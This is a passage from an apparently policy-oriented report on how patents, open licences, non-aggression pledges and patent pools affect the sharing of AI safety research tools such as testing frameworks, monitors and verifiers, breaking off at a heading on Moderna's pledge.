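| Improving training from human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 3% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0% |

The zero in the bottom row could mean that the companies had done no such work by July 2024, or that they had done some and kept it secret. A funder considering research on control would want to know which, because it might otherwise pay for work that already exists.

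Delaney and his co-authors write that a company might not publish because a paper could help competitors and attackers or inform foreign governments, and because writing it takes effort the company may prefer to spend elsewhere. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, but some work on resisting attacks is safer kept private. Thorn restricts its dataset for the same reason.

Training from human feedback is the largest category in the table despite its obvious commercial value, so the table does not show that commercial value simply leads to secrecy. Companies may do so much of this work that it would be the largest category even if they published only a small share. Delaney and colleagues could not tell from published papers whether this was the case, so they looked at companies' incentives to do each kind of research.

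A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading companies and universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. This gap matters more for anyone building tools outside the companies, because outsiders with access to a model can run their own tests before release but have no substitute for a company's records of what went wrong afterwards.

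An idea can become public even when a company doesn't release the tool built on it, as happened with text watermarking. A language model picks each word partly at random. A watermark replaces that randomness with choices that look random but depend on a secret key, so anyone with the key can later check a text for the pattern. Scott Aaronson devised such a scheme at OpenAI in 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders decided not to deploy it, mostly because they feared customers would switch to a competitor without a watermark. He never wrote the paper, which he blames on his own delay, but he gave many talks about the idea, and other researchers took it up.

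Google DeepMind later published its own watermark and released the code. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* cites the slides by Aaronson and Kirchner and reports a test on about 20 million chatbot responses. The share of favourable ratings differed by 0.01% between watermarked and ordinary text, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the fear that watermarking would drive customers away by lowering quality. According to Aaronson, Google still restricts who can check a text for its watermark, so the published method is of little use to teachers who want to know whether a student used its model, and a patent pledge would not help them. Anthropic, which has adopted a similar scheme, says that it will let anyone check.

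Unlike a patent, secrecy leaves outsiders free to work out the method for themselves. They mostly lose the time and money they spend repeating the work.

### Twenty years is a long time

Supporters of pledges can accept all this and still want one, because a patent lasts about twenty years and its owner can sell it. A monitoring method that a company patented in 2024 could remain under patent until about 2044, and by then the company may have new managers or the patent may have a new owner.

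AI patents already change hands often. OpenAI got 20 of its 69 patent families by buying companies. PatentVest reports that Anthropic owns about 17 families and filed only one of them itself, on an agent that operates software, with a priority date of 20 March 2024. Even that one may have originated outside Anthropic. Another Anthropic patent, *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents*, published on Justia, is based on provisional applications with the same date. Several of those applications are named after products made by Adept, an AI start-up, and the patent's description still uses "we" to mean Adept. If a start-up's agent patents can pass to Anthropic, a failed safety company's patents could pass to a buyer whose only business is collecting licence fees. A developer could not deter such a buyer by threatening to countersue, because the buyer makes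 no AI products.

Companies can also change their minds about patents, so their past filings may not predict what they do later. OpenAI had filed nothing before mid-2022, but IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reports that it had since asked for highly accelerated grants, which would give it enforceable rights sooner.

However, most safety methods will probably be obsolete long before their patents expire, and courts may strike down some of the patents first. The risk is greatest for a method that becomes a standard. If regulators came to require a particular kind of monitor on every AI agent in 2030, a patent on that monitor filed in 2024 would still have about fourteen years left, and developers could no longer avoid the patent by choosing a different method.

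## Permissive licences: what MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC-BY grant

A team that publishes its work still has to give people permission to use it, usually through a standard licence. Teams usually choose the MIT licence or Apache 2.0 for software, and CC BY (Creative Commons Attribution) for writing and data. All three allow commercial use free of charge, with no promise from the author about quality. They differ mainly in how they treat the author's patents.

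### MIT

The MIT licence is fewer than 200 words long. Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* allows anyone who obtains a copy to "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes using, copying, modifying, distributing, sublicensing and selling it. The only condition is that all copies or substantial portions of the software include the copyright notice and the permission notice. Nobody has to publish their changes or tell the author about them. If the university team released its testing tool under this licence, a company could build it into a closed product and credit the team only in the list of notices that many programs have in an "About" menu.

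The rest of the text is a disclaimer. The software comes "as is", and the authors accept no liability. They also give no warranty of non-infringement, so they don't promise that the software doesn't violate other people's rights. The licence does not contain the word "patent", and if Columbia sued the company under its malware patents, the company could not make the university team cover the cost.

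### Apache 2.0

Apache 2.0 is much longer than MIT, largely because it covers matters that MIT leaves open. The copyright permission in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) is about as broad as MIT's, and is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. Anyone who redistributes the software must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, keep the existing notices in the source code, and reproduce the credits from the original's NOTICE file if it has one.

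Under section 5, anything a person deliberately submits to the project is covered by the same licence unless they say otherwise. Section 6 grants no trademark rights, so a start-up could sell a modified version of the team's tool but could not market it under the team's name. Sections 7 and 8 disclaim warranties and liability much as MIT does. Section 9 lets a company that redistributes the tool sell a guarantee with it, provided the company takes sole responsibility for the guarantee and protects the contributors from any resulting claims.

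Under section 3 of Apache 2.0, each contributor licenses its own patents to everyone who receives the software. A contributor is a person or organisation that submits code, or on whose behalf someone else submits it. The licence treats an organisation and its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies as one entity, so by that definition a subsidiary that contributes code also licenses its parent's patents.

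A university researcher who contributes in a personal capacity can license only patents that they control, and the university may own all of them. The Apache Software Foundation, the charity that wrote Apache 2.0, has each regular contributor sign an agreement stating that the code is theirs to license. According to its *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing*, employers can sign a companion document to remove any doubt, but the foundation has never required this. A funder that wants a university's patents included should therefore get the university itself to release the code.

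The Apache 2.0 patent grant covers only those of a contributor's patent claims that someone would necessarily infringe by using the contribution, either alone or combined with the software as it stood when the contributor submitted it. Kaufman (2018) explains in *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license* that if the grant did not cover the combination, a company could contribute a harmless-looking piece that completed its own patented invention inside the project, and then charge the users.

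Suppose a company has patented a method of recording an AI agent's actions and freezing the agent when an action looks dangerous. If the company contributes freezing code to a testing tool that already records actions, the combination carries out the patented method, so the company has licensed its patent to the tool's users. If the company instead contributes only the recording code and someone else adds the freezing code a year later, then on the foundation's reading the company has licensed nothing that covers the combination and could sue people who use it. Kaufman notes that another licensor might read the clause differently, but doubts that such a reading would succeed. The foundation also says that if a contributor later acquires a patent covering what it contributed, users get a licence to that patent too.

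Under Apache 2.0, a user loses the patent licence for a piece of software by suing anyone, even in a counterclaim, on the ground that the software infringes the user's own patent. The loss takes effect on the day the user files the claim, and the copyright licence continues. A start-up could sue the university that released a tool over an unrelated invention and keep using the tool. The clause does not deter a firm that buys patents to collect fees and never uses the tool, because that firm has no licence to lose.

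### CC BY

Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International* lets anyone copy, share and adapt the material in any format. Anyone who shares it must credit the creator, keep the notices, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. A single link to a page with this information can be enough. Users may not suggest that the author endorses them, or add terms or technical locks that restrict what later recipients can do. A user who breaks the conditions loses the permission automatically, but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The licence also covers the database right, a separate European right in collections of data, so it suits a set of test prompts as well as a paper.

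CC BY explicitly excludes patent rights. If a university holds a patent on a method described in a CC BY paper, a reader may translate, reprint and sell the paper, but still needs the university's permission to use the method.

Creative Commons advises against using its own licences for software, partly because they grant no patent rights. They also have no terms on source code and do not combine well with the major software licences. Creative Commons does recommend them for documentation, and it accepts CC0, its tool for giving up copyright altogether, as suitable for software. Hackaday's *Why Fedora Decided To Give CC0 Licensed Code The Boot* (2022) reports that Fedora, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, stopped accepting code under CC0 in 2022 because the author keeps any patent rights. If a funder put a whole programme under CC BY for simplicity, people who use its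 software would be worse off than under MIT, which at least leaves room to argue that the author gave permission under its patents.

### Why projects offer MIT and Apache 2.0 together

Bluesky, a social network company, publishes code that users may take under MIT, Apache 2.0 or both, and gives Apache's additional patent assurance as its reason. MIT remains on offer because some projects cannot accept Apache code. The Apache Software Foundation cites the view of the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, that Apache 2.0 is incompatible with version 2 of the GPL because its patent termination and indemnification terms add requirements that version 2 lacks. The restriction matters in practice because version 2 still governs the Linux kernel. With a dual licence, a GPL project can take the code under MIT, while a company whose lawyers worry about patents can take it under Apache.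 Protocol Labs chose the combination partly so that projects building on its code could decide for themselves.

Lawyers disagree about how much patent protection users give up by choosing MIT-licensed software. Peterson (2018), a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, thinks they give up very little. In *Why so little love for the patent grant in the MIT License?*, he relies on a 1927 US Supreme Court ruling that any language from which a person may properly infer the patent owner's consent counts as a licence. The MIT grant names neither copyright nor patents, yet nobody doubts that it covers copyright, and he finds permission to deal in software "without restriction" hard to reconcile with a reserved right to sue. In more than 20 years of watching people contribute code under MIT, he had seen no sign that they expected to charge patent fees later. PLI, a US publisher of legal practice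 guides, is more cautious, but considers MIT more likely to include patent rights than the similar BSD licence because words such as "use" and "sell" come from patent law.

If a court found no patent licence in the text, the user could still argue for an implied one, which the court infers from the patent owner's actions. In Peterson's example, a company sold machines that bent the ends of metal ducts so that customers could join them by a method the company had patented. A US court held that the sale gave the customers permission to use the method. Villa (2016), in *React's license*, warns that other courts, even in the same country, may not reach the same result. Rosen (2016), in *Views on React licensing?*, adds that an implied licence would let people use the software they received but might not cover versions they modified. That limit would be a problem for safety tools, because a company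 that adopts a monitor usually has to adapt it to its own agents.

A user can avoid the uncertainty by taking the code under both licences, but must then accept Apache's extra duties and its termination clause. Because users can choose either licence, a company that sued over the tool could say it had taken the code under MIT, which has no termination clause, and argue that its permission survived the lawsuit.

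### Facebook and React

Facebook released React, its popular library for building web pages, under the permissive BSD licence. It put the patent terms, which were tougher than Apache 2.0's, in a separate file called *Additional Grant of Patent Rights Version 2*. The grant covered only the Facebook patents that React infringed on its own, not those a user would infringe by modifying React or combining it with other software. The larger difference from Apache 2.0 was which lawsuits would end the licence.

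| A React user files a patent suit | Patent licence under Apache's terms | Patent licence under Facebook's terms |
|---|---|---|
| against anyone, over React itself | Ends | Ends |
| against Facebook, over an unrelated product | Continues | Ends |
| against another company, over a Facebook service it uses | Continues | Ends |

Facebook made an exception for a user who answered a Facebook lawsuit with an unrelated counterclaim. The user would have kept the copyright licence in every case. The Open Source Initiative's *React to React* noted that older open-source licences contained comparable terms, but that Facebook's were broader than those in Apache 2.0 or version 3 of the GPL.

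In July 2017 the Apache Software Foundation put Facebook's BSD+patents terms in Category X, its list of licences that Apache products may not include (*ASF 3rd Party License Policy*). Chris Mattmann, its head of legal affairs, announced the decision on an Apache mailing list (*Facebook BSD+patents license and Apache products*, 2017). He barred new uses at once and gave projects that already relied on such code until 31 August to replace it or do without. The foundation said the terms passed risk to the people who reuse its software, in a way that favoured Facebook (InfoQ, 2017). It wants to be a "universal donor", meaning that anyone can build on its code.

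Facebook refused to change course, saying in *Explaining React's license* that its success had made it a larger target for baseless patent suits, and that everyone might face fewer of them if other companies adopted the clause widely. According to RedMonk's *Facebook’s About Face* (2017), the general counsel of Automattic, the company that leads WordPress, saw little problem with the terms. Automattic's Matt Mullenweg then decided to drop React anyway, because so many people redistribute WordPress, the software behind roughly one website in four by some counts, and would have inherited the uncertainty. Thirty-five days after its refusal, Facebook announced that it would move React to MIT. In *Relicensing React, Jest, Flow, and Immutable.js*, Facebook admitted that many teams had already gone through choosing a replacement and that it did not expect to win them back.

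The clause probably threatened very few of these users. Several lawyers thought it mattered mainly to companies with large patent portfolios that might sue Facebook, and a commentator quoted by InfoQ had looked for Facebook patents covering React and found none. The move to MIT left users with no explicit patent licence, and RedMonk concluded that Facebook had solved one patent problem by creating another. Even so, the objections were no longer a reason to avoid React, because developers and their lawyers already knew MIT. A funder that writes its own licence for safety tools, even a generous one, should expect some organisations to refuse the tools rather than study the terms.

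### Copyleft, and a safety condition that travels with the code

A drawback of familiar permissive licences is that companies can take code without giving anything back. The Apache Software Foundation tells people who improve its software that they may keep their changes secret. A company could likewise retrain an open safety classifier on private records of attacks and sell the better version as a closed product.

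Copyleft prevents some of this, because the company would have to release the source code of any modified version it distributed. The GPL is also stricter about patents held by outsiders. Under the version 2 text reproduced in Google's licensing guide, a company may not distribute a program if it has to pay another firm for a patent licence that does not let later recipients share the program royalty-free. But the GPL's conditions apply only to distribution, and AI companies often run their software on their own servers and sell access to it. The AGPL, a variant of the GPL, extends the duty to share source code to modified software that people use over a network.

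Vendrov and Kozak, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed using the same mechanism for AI safety. They observed that AI research builds heavily on existing code and models, almost all of it under permissive licences. Their proposed licence would allow use only by people who committed to certain safety practices, and would apply the same condition to everything built on top. If most of the existing code and models carried this licence, the developers of the first artificial general intelligence would probably have accepted the condition at some point. The licence would contain broad principles and specific clauses that a court could enforce. A later-version clause could add safety measures not yet invented. A committee of respected people from AI safety and policy could judge violations, perhaps with the help of an automated benchmark, and lawsuits would be the last resort.

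Readers of the post raised two main objections. One reader doubted that anybody could turn the principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to tell whether the company was complying. Another pointed out that large companies take great care to avoid GPL code and write their own versions, and saw no reason they would treat a safety licence differently. Vendrov replied that the GPL threatens a company's ability to keep its software proprietary, whereas most safety clauses would add only a small overhead. He conceded that companies might balk at a clause that let a third party change the terms later.

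Vendrov is probably right that a safety condition would burden companies less than the GPL, but users abandoned React over a clause that would have had no effect on most of them. The GPL is also easier to enforce than a safety licence would be, because outsiders can often find GPL code in a product that a company has distributed, but they usually can't tell whether a company trained its model carefully. As long as most AI code comes under permissive licences, a company that dislikes the safety condition can often find a substitute.

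The LGPL, a milder copyleft licence than the GPL, also kept the character-detection library chardet out of Python's standard library, the set of modules that comes with the language. Corbet reports that it blocked other modules that depended on chardet as well. A funder that mainly wants people to use a safety tool therefore has a strong reason to choose MIT or Apache 2.0, but those licences give it no legal say over how people use the tool. An attacker may run an MIT-licensed testing framework on the same terms as a defender, and a developer may run it once, ignore the results and release the model.

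### Restricting who may use the work

*UK.gov wants an almost open license for public AI projects* (Fay, 2025) describes an "almost open" licence proposed by officials working on AI for the UK government. A government team had built Red Box, a tool that helps officials analyse documents and write briefings, and had published the code. Laura Gilbert, who had directed the team, said that a company soon repackaged the code and sold it back to the government. Under the proposed licence, anyone could read the code and experiment with it. Public bodies, charities and businesses creating economic value in the UK could also use it. The government would not necessarily allow other uses, and taxpayers would share in the profits from commercial uses. In February 2025 a working group was still discussing the idea with counterparts abroad, including Canada's Vector Institute.

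Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology body OpenUK, said that her organisation could support the effort but that software with any restriction on use is not open source. Under an open-source licence, she said, "you enable your competitors". The government loses little by turning foreign users away from a tool like Red Box, which mainly saves British officials time. But people in Britain are safer if American and Chinese companies also run a monitor for AI agents. A licence that kept those companies out would protect the taxpayer's share of the revenue but reduce the public benefit that justified the funding.

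### When AI writes the code

A developer can enforce conditions such as attribution, copyleft or a limit on use only because copying the code without permission would infringe copyright. AI coding tools weaken this control because the developer may not own copyright in code that an AI system wrote, and a rival can use an AI system to replace code that the developer does own.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects only what a human author contributes, and that writing prompts for current tools does not give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. Programmers can still own the parts they wrote, their creative changes to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of the material. A team that had a coding agent write most of its tool might therefore own only scattered parts of it. This would hardly matter under MIT,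 since other people could do almost anything with the code anyway, and the only difference is that they could drop the credit. But under the GPL or Vendrov and Kozak's safety licence, a company could copy the unprotected parts and ignore the conditions.

The rewriting problem arose in the chardet dispute, in which Dan Blanchard replaced the LGPL library with a version written by Claude and released it under MIT. Programmers have long used a "clean room" to copy what a program does without copying its code. In 1982, one team at Compaq studied the basic control software of IBM's personal computer and wrote a specification, and a separate team built a replacement from it. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, says that such a project used to take several teams weeks or months, and that coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

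Blanchard admitted that his rewrite lacked that separation because he had maintained the old code for more than a decade, but he argued that the result mattered more than the procedure. He had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and pointed to the similarity score of under 1.3%, where other releases had mostly scored 80% to 93%. Willison noted that Claude had looked at one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties, and had very likely seen the whole library in its training data. He still leaned towards thinking the rewrite legitimate. Richard Fontana, one of the lawyers who wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, agreed with Meeker in March 2026 that nobody had shown protected material surviving in the new version, and so saw no basis for requiring it to carry the LGPL. His experience gives his view considerable weight,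 though it does not bind any court.

If the courts come to agree with Fontana, a developer who dislikes the conditions on a safety tool could have an agent rewrite the tool. Chardet was easy to rewrite because it is a small library with a clear function and many tests to check the new version against. A safety classifier would be harder to replace, because its value lies in what it learned from its training data, and rewriting the surrounding code does not reproduce that.

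Rewriting software does not get around a patent, which covers the method whoever writes the code. The patent grant in Apache 2.0 applies to the software that the contributors released, so someone who switches to a complete rewrite may lose that licence and face a claim from the university that released the original. To protect that user, the university would have to promise not to enforce the patent, whatever code people use to carry out the method.

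## How a patent non-aggression pledge works

A patent non-aggression pledge makes this promise to everyone. Protocol Labs wrote one of the shortest, and Bluesky adopted it on 1 October 2025. At the time, Bluesky was taking parts of its protocol, the rules programs on its network use to communicate, to the IETF, an internet standards body (Bluesky, 2025). The patent grant in Bluesky's Apache 2.0 licence would not cover developers who implemented the published protocol entirely in their own code.

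In its patent non-aggression pledge, Bluesky promises that it "will not enforce any of the patents on any software invention" it owns now or in the future, except against parties that commit certain hostile acts.

### What the sentence covers

Bluesky Social's pledge binds only Bluesky Social, so a patent that belonged to a subsidiary might fall outside it. The *Patent Pledge* from Hiro, a blockchain company, also binds any subsidiary that Hiro controls.

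The promise extends to patents that Bluesky has not yet applied for and to any it may buy. Hiro instead lists twelve US patents, and Google's *Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge* likewise covers only certain patents. A list shows users exactly which patents are covered, but a company can leave its most valuable patents off it.

Anyone can benefit from Bluesky's pledge without paying, registering or using Bluesky's code. Hiro's and Google's pledges protect only free and open-source software, so a company that sells a closed-source safety product could rely on a pledge worded like Bluesky's but not on one worded like theirs.

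A party forfeits the protection if it "files, threatens, or voluntarily participates in" any patent infringement claim against Bluesky, or one against anybody else over their use or distribution of technology that Bluesky created. A threatening letter is enough, but handing over documents under a court order is not, because it isn't voluntary. Someone who sues Bluesky over copyright, or who asks a patent office to cancel one of its patents, keeps the protection. Hiro's pledge is easier to forfeit, because a claim over any kind of intellectual property can end the protection, and so can a financial stake in another party's claim, such as that of an investor who pays for a lawsuit.

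Facebook's patent terms for React were similarly broad, but Bluesky's users would lose less by suing. Those using its code under Apache 2.0 would keep that licence's patent grant if they sued Bluesky over something unrelated, and would lose only the wider protection for their own code.

Unlike Facebook's terms, the Bluesky sentence has no exception for counterclaims. If Bluesky broke its promise and sued a company, the company might file a patent counterclaim. Bluesky could then argue that the company had forfeited its protection, though a judge might reject that argument. It is also unclear whether a party regains protection by dropping its claim. DBOS, a software company that adapted Google's pledge, says it will make reasonable efforts to withdraw a lawsuit it filed by mistake within 60 days of learning that the defendant's software qualifies for protection.

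### From Twitter's contract to Protocol Labs' pledge

The exception for hostile parties goes back to a contract Twitter wrote for its engineers. Engineers normally sign their patents over to their employer, which can then use or sell them as it likes. In April 2012 Twitter published a draft alternative, the Innovator's Patent Agreement, which The Next Web's *Twitter’s Innovator’s Patent Agreement* (2012) reproduced in full. Engineers would still transfer their patents, but Twitter would need written permission from all the inventors to use a patent for anything except a "Defensive Purpose".

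Twitter defined defence broadly. It could assert a patent against anyone who had brought an intellectual property suit against Twitter or its users, or who had filed a patent suit against any company in the past ten years, unless that suit answered a threat. A phone maker that had filed such a suit against a competitor would therefore have had no protection, even if it had never quarrelled with Twitter. Belcher and Casey (2016) point out in *Hacking the Patent System* that a later owner of the patent could use the ten-year clause too, including a patent assertion entity, or "patent troll", which acquires patents to collect fees and makes no products.

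Blockstream, which develops Bitcoin technology, published a stricter version in July 2016. Its *Patent Agreement* omits the ten-year clause and another that let the company use patents "otherwise to deter" a threat. The owner may act only against a party that has brought, threatened or joined a patent suit against the owner, or one against its users and business partners over Blockstream's products or inventions. Blockstream also made a pledge to the public, with as much language as it could include to make the pledge pass to a new owner along with the patent.

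Protocol Labs, which applied for its first patents in 2018, adopted Blockstream's inventor agreement and a streamlined form of its pledge. Its public repository for the documents dates from February 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *permissive-license-stack*. The streamlined pledge is easier to read and copy, but it has no language about new owners, for which Protocol Labs relies on the inventor agreement. Bluesky's announcement contains the pledge but no inventor agreement.

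### Four cases

Suppose a laboratory invents a way to verify AI systems. Its program searches for a mathematical proof that the software controlling part of a power grid will never push the grid outside safe limits. The laboratory patents the method, releases the program and adopts the pledge using Protocol Labs' wording.

A rival reads the laboratory's paper, writes its own verifier and sells it as a closed product. Under the pledge, the laboratory cannot use its patent to stop the rival or collect a fee, even though the rival uses none of the laboratory's code.

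If the rival sues the laboratory, even over a patent unrelated to verification, the rival loses its protection under all of the laboratory's software patents, and the laboratory can countersue over the verifier. This happens even if the laboratory really does infringe the rival's patent, so the rival has to weigh what it could win against what it earns from its verifier. A likely result is a settlement in which each side licenses the other's patents.

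The rival could instead sue a grid operator that runs the laboratory's program, claiming that the program infringes one of the rival's patents. The rival would lose its protection here too, so the laboratory could enforce its patent against the rival even though nobody has sued the laboratory. But the pledge does not oblige the laboratory to help the operator, and the operator cannot make it pay for a lawsuit. If the rival sued over the operator's billing software, the rival would keep its protection. The outcome is less certain if the operator runs a verifier that a third company wrote from the laboratory's paper, because a court might not regard that verifier as technology the laboratory "created". Hiro avoids this problem by referring to technologies that its patents claim or that Hiro invented.

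Finally, the laboratory runs short of money and sells the patent to an assertion entity. The pledge covers patents that the laboratory owns and does not mention buyers, so the new owner can argue that it never promised anything and demand fees from the rival, the operator and everyone else who adopted the method.

### When the patent changes hands

Blockstream's version of the inventor agreement states that the company's promises run with the patent and bind any later owner, as well as any exclusive licensee with the right to sue. Whenever the company transfers the patent, it must also pass on the promises as a burden on the patent. Twitter's *Brewing our first IPA patent, and new adopters* (2013) explained that the company would keep a signed copy of the agreement in the patent's public file to warn buyers.

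The inventors also keep a permanent licence, which they can use only to enforce the promises. If the assertion entity sues the peaceful rival, any inventor can give the rival a free written sublicence. According to Belcher and Casey, this lets the inventor end the lawsuit. The sublicence is void if the inventor asks for money in return. If an inventor dies, the right passes to their heirs.

The laboratory's users would therefore depend on finding an inventor, or an heir, who is willing to sign, and on the courts. Belcher and Casey thought it unclear whether courts would hold a buyer to such terms, and warned that a bankruptcy court might cancel them so that the patent would fetch more for creditors. Schultz and Urban (2012) report in *Protecting Open Innovation* that when the web services firm Commerce One went bankrupt, 39 patents on basic web protocols went to auction, and Silicon Valley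 feared that a patent assertion entity would buy them.

A sale also changes who the patent can be used against in defence, because "owner" in the agreement's definition then means the buyer. An ordinary company that buys the patent can use it against anyone who has ever brought a patent suit against that company, including people on good terms with the laboratory. An assertion entity gains little from this, because it makes nothing that could infringe a patent and so has rarely faced such a suit.

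Hiro tries to solve the problem by promising to make every buyer sign a contract to honour the pledge and to require the same of the next buyer. This works as long as Hiro and each later owner remember to do it.

A patent holder can also give up control without selling, by granting an exclusive licence. According to Creative Commons' *Research Non-Assertion Pledge Drafter's Notes*, an exclusive licensee in some countries can sue for infringement independently of the owner. If a university licensed a patent exclusively to a start-up and then pledged not to enforce it, the start-up might still be able to sue researchers. The notes urge owners to exclude such patents from the pledge. A funder that wants a pledge to survive both sales and exclusive licences could require its grant holders to sign an inventor agreement as well.

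### What counts as a software invention

The pledge does not define "software invention". The laboratory's verification method almost certainly qualifies because it runs as a program. A chip that checks proofs faster and a circuit that cuts the power when a proof fails probably do not. Many patents on programs also mention a processor and memory, so a pledger trying to avoid the pledge could argue that such a patent covers a machine rather than software.

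Blockstream left hardware out of most of its pledge. It explained that the economics of hardware differ, that it had not given hardware as much thought, and that it could not revoke a commitment once made. It had no hardware patents at the time and promised to list any it obtained, to make clear what the pledge covered.

Vague terms can hurt the pledger too. In a handbook on managing intellectual property, Krattiger advises owners to specify exactly which rights they will not enforce and in which fields. Otherwise, someone the owner never meant to protect might escape liability through equitable estoppel, a rule that can stop owners from going back on what they led others to expect. A funder whose safety programme might produce chips or sensors would do better to state whether the pledge covers them.

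### Why pay for a patent and promise not to use it

A single patent takes years to obtain and, according to Belcher and Casey, can cost $20,000 or more in legal fees. Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018) note in *Green Technology Diffusion* that a pledger also keeps paying to maintain the patent. A holder that will not charge for the patent needs some other return on that money.

The usual answer is defensive patenting, which Schultz and Urban describe as obtaining patents to deter lawsuits rather than to earn fees or shut out competitors. A company that makes products will hesitate to sue a firm that can sue it back. A larger portfolio is a stronger deterrent because a potential plaintiff's lawyers may have to study hundreds of possible counterclaims. Microsoft, which was filing for about 3,000 patents a year at the time, could justify the cost, but a volunteer project or a small non-profit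 usually could not. The laboratory with its one verification patent could deter a competing seller of verifiers, but probably not a large technology company that had no use for the method.

Defensive patents do not deter patent assertion entities, because these entities have no products that could infringe. LOT Network (2025), a group of companies that protects its members from such entities, expected them to account for 91% of US patent suits against high-tech companies in 2025. A pledger should therefore not expect its own patents to protect it from most of the suits it faces. Defensive patents may still deter other companies, since the figure does not count suits that were never filed.

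A company may also patent an invention to keep others from doing so. In its pledge, which the digital rights group EFF quoted in 2016, Blockstream described the choice as "to work in secret, or to patent as a defensive strategy". This leaves out a cheaper option, which is to publish. ARIA (2024) preferred secrecy for one part of its Safeguarded AI programme, where it expected trade secrets to suit most inventions and allowed patents without a pledge.

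A defensive publication relies on the rule that an invention must be new to be patented. Once the laboratory has posted its verification method online, nobody else should be able to patent it. The laboratory pays no fees and has no patent that an assertion entity could later acquire.

Publishing an invention stops others from patenting it only if the patent examiner finds the publication. Belcher and Casey say that US examiners have little time, often miss earlier inventions and rely heavily on older patents as evidence of what already exists. If an examiner misses the laboratory's paper and grants the patent, someone has to challenge it. Blockstream considered such challenges difficult, expensive and unpredictable even with good evidence, so it was also trying to make its published work easier for the patent office to find. Publication does not affect patents that others applied for earlier,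 or stop them from patenting improvements. It also gives the laboratory no patent to use in a countersuit.

For most safety research, a publication that patent examiners can easily find seems better value than a patent with a non-aggression pledge. The patent makes more sense for a group that expects a competitor to sue and has the money to countersue.

### Other arrangements and their price

Patent holders can also join a group in which each member benefits from the others' promises. The table compares such groups with a single company's pledge and with publication, using LOT Network's and Open Invention Network's fees.

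| Arrangement | Whose patent suits it stops | Who benefits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol Labs pledge | The pledger's | Anyone who does not attack | The pledger's income from licensing |
| Defensive Patent License | Other members' | Members | Free licences to all members under every patent one owns |
| LOT Network | Those of assertion entities that acquire members' patents | Companies that joined before the transfer | Up to $20,000 a year; free below $25 million in revenue |
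| Open Invention Network | Other members', over listed open-source software | Members | Up to $24,000 a year, with a free tier, and a licence under one's own patents for the listed software |
| Royalty-free standard | Participants', over products that follow the standard | Anyone who implements it | Time spent agreeing the standard, and participants' royalties |
| Defensive publication | Those of anyone who would have patented the invention later | Everyone | The work of writing it up |

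The *Defensive Patent License*, which Schultz and Urban devised, resembles copyleft. Members offer one another free licences under all their patents, present and future, and can still sue outsiders. A company can join even if it owns no patents. It posts a commitment on a public website, then contacts each member whose licence it wants. It can leave with 180 days' notice. The licences it has granted continue, but the other members may start charging for those it received. A member that sells a patent to an outsider without making the buyer honour the terms can lose its own licences.

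By December 2015 the scheme had two members, the Internet Archive and the activist John Gilmore, and 23 patents. Contreras and colleagues reported in 2018 that it still had few members. A new member gains little from such a small pool, and anyone with many patents has to commit them all. A university could hardly put its drug patents into the pool for the sake of a tool that tests AI models.

LOT Network asks much less of its members. Each member grants the others a licence that takes effect only if one of its patents reaches an assertion entity. McCarthy Tétrault's *LOT Network* defines this as an entity that earns more than half its revenue from asserting patents, or whose senior management has approved a plan to do so. Under the *Sample LOT Agreement* (2021), members are also released, just before the transfer, from claims over past infringement. Members can otherwise use their patents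 as they like, including against each other, as IBM did when it sued Airbnb in 2020.

By November 2025 LOT Network had more than 5,700 members, whose nearly six million patents and applications included about 24% of active US patents. Google and Microsoft belong to it, as do four of the five largest filers of generative AI patents. LOT estimates that defending a suit from an assertion entity can cost more than $4 million, so even its highest membership fee is small by comparison. But a company is protected only if it joins before the patent is transferred. In 2025, assertion entities used patents that had once belonged to members to sue six companies outside the network. If the laboratory joined and later sold its verification patent to such an entity, the other members could keep using the method safely, but a hospital outside the network would not be protected.

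Members of Open Invention Network, which began in 2005 with the Linux operating system, license their patents to one another for the programs on a list called the Linux System. The *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* also gives each member a licence to the organisation's own patents for any product. A member loses that licence if it sues another member over the listed software, and it can transfer its patents only subject to the agreement. FOSS Force (2026) compares the arrangement to the Cold War's mutually assured destruction.

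In January 2026 Open Invention Network (2026) reported more than 4,000 members with over three million patents, and added more than 650 packages to its list of covered software. Members must sign a new agreement to benefit from the additions, and larger members must pay fees. The members' protection extends to a safety tool only if it is on the list, so its developers would have to persuade the organisation to add it.

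Standards bodies can obtain patent promises from the companies that write a standard together, but most of these promises still allow royalties. Maracke and Metzger (2016) observe in *Playing Nice with Patents* that most voluntary patent commitments only oblige the holder to license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Sun Microsystems went further in 2005, when it irrevocably promised not to enforce its patents against any implementation of OpenDocument, a format for office files (Cover Pages, 2005). The standards body OASIS approved a non-assertion option for its standards in 2009.

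A pledge that covers only the patents needed to implement a standard would suit a shared proof format that lets any company's checker read any verifier's proofs. Participants in the standard could still charge for a patented method of finding the proofs.

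## Whether a pledge binds: Moderna in court and OpenAI's promise

Courts had hardly considered whether a company can enforce its patents after pledging not to, until the vaccine maker Moderna sued two competitors despite a promise it had made during the COVID-19 pandemic. The English High Court ruled on that promise on 2 July 2024. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning bears on any company that has announced on its website that it will not enforce its AI patents.

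### Moderna's promise

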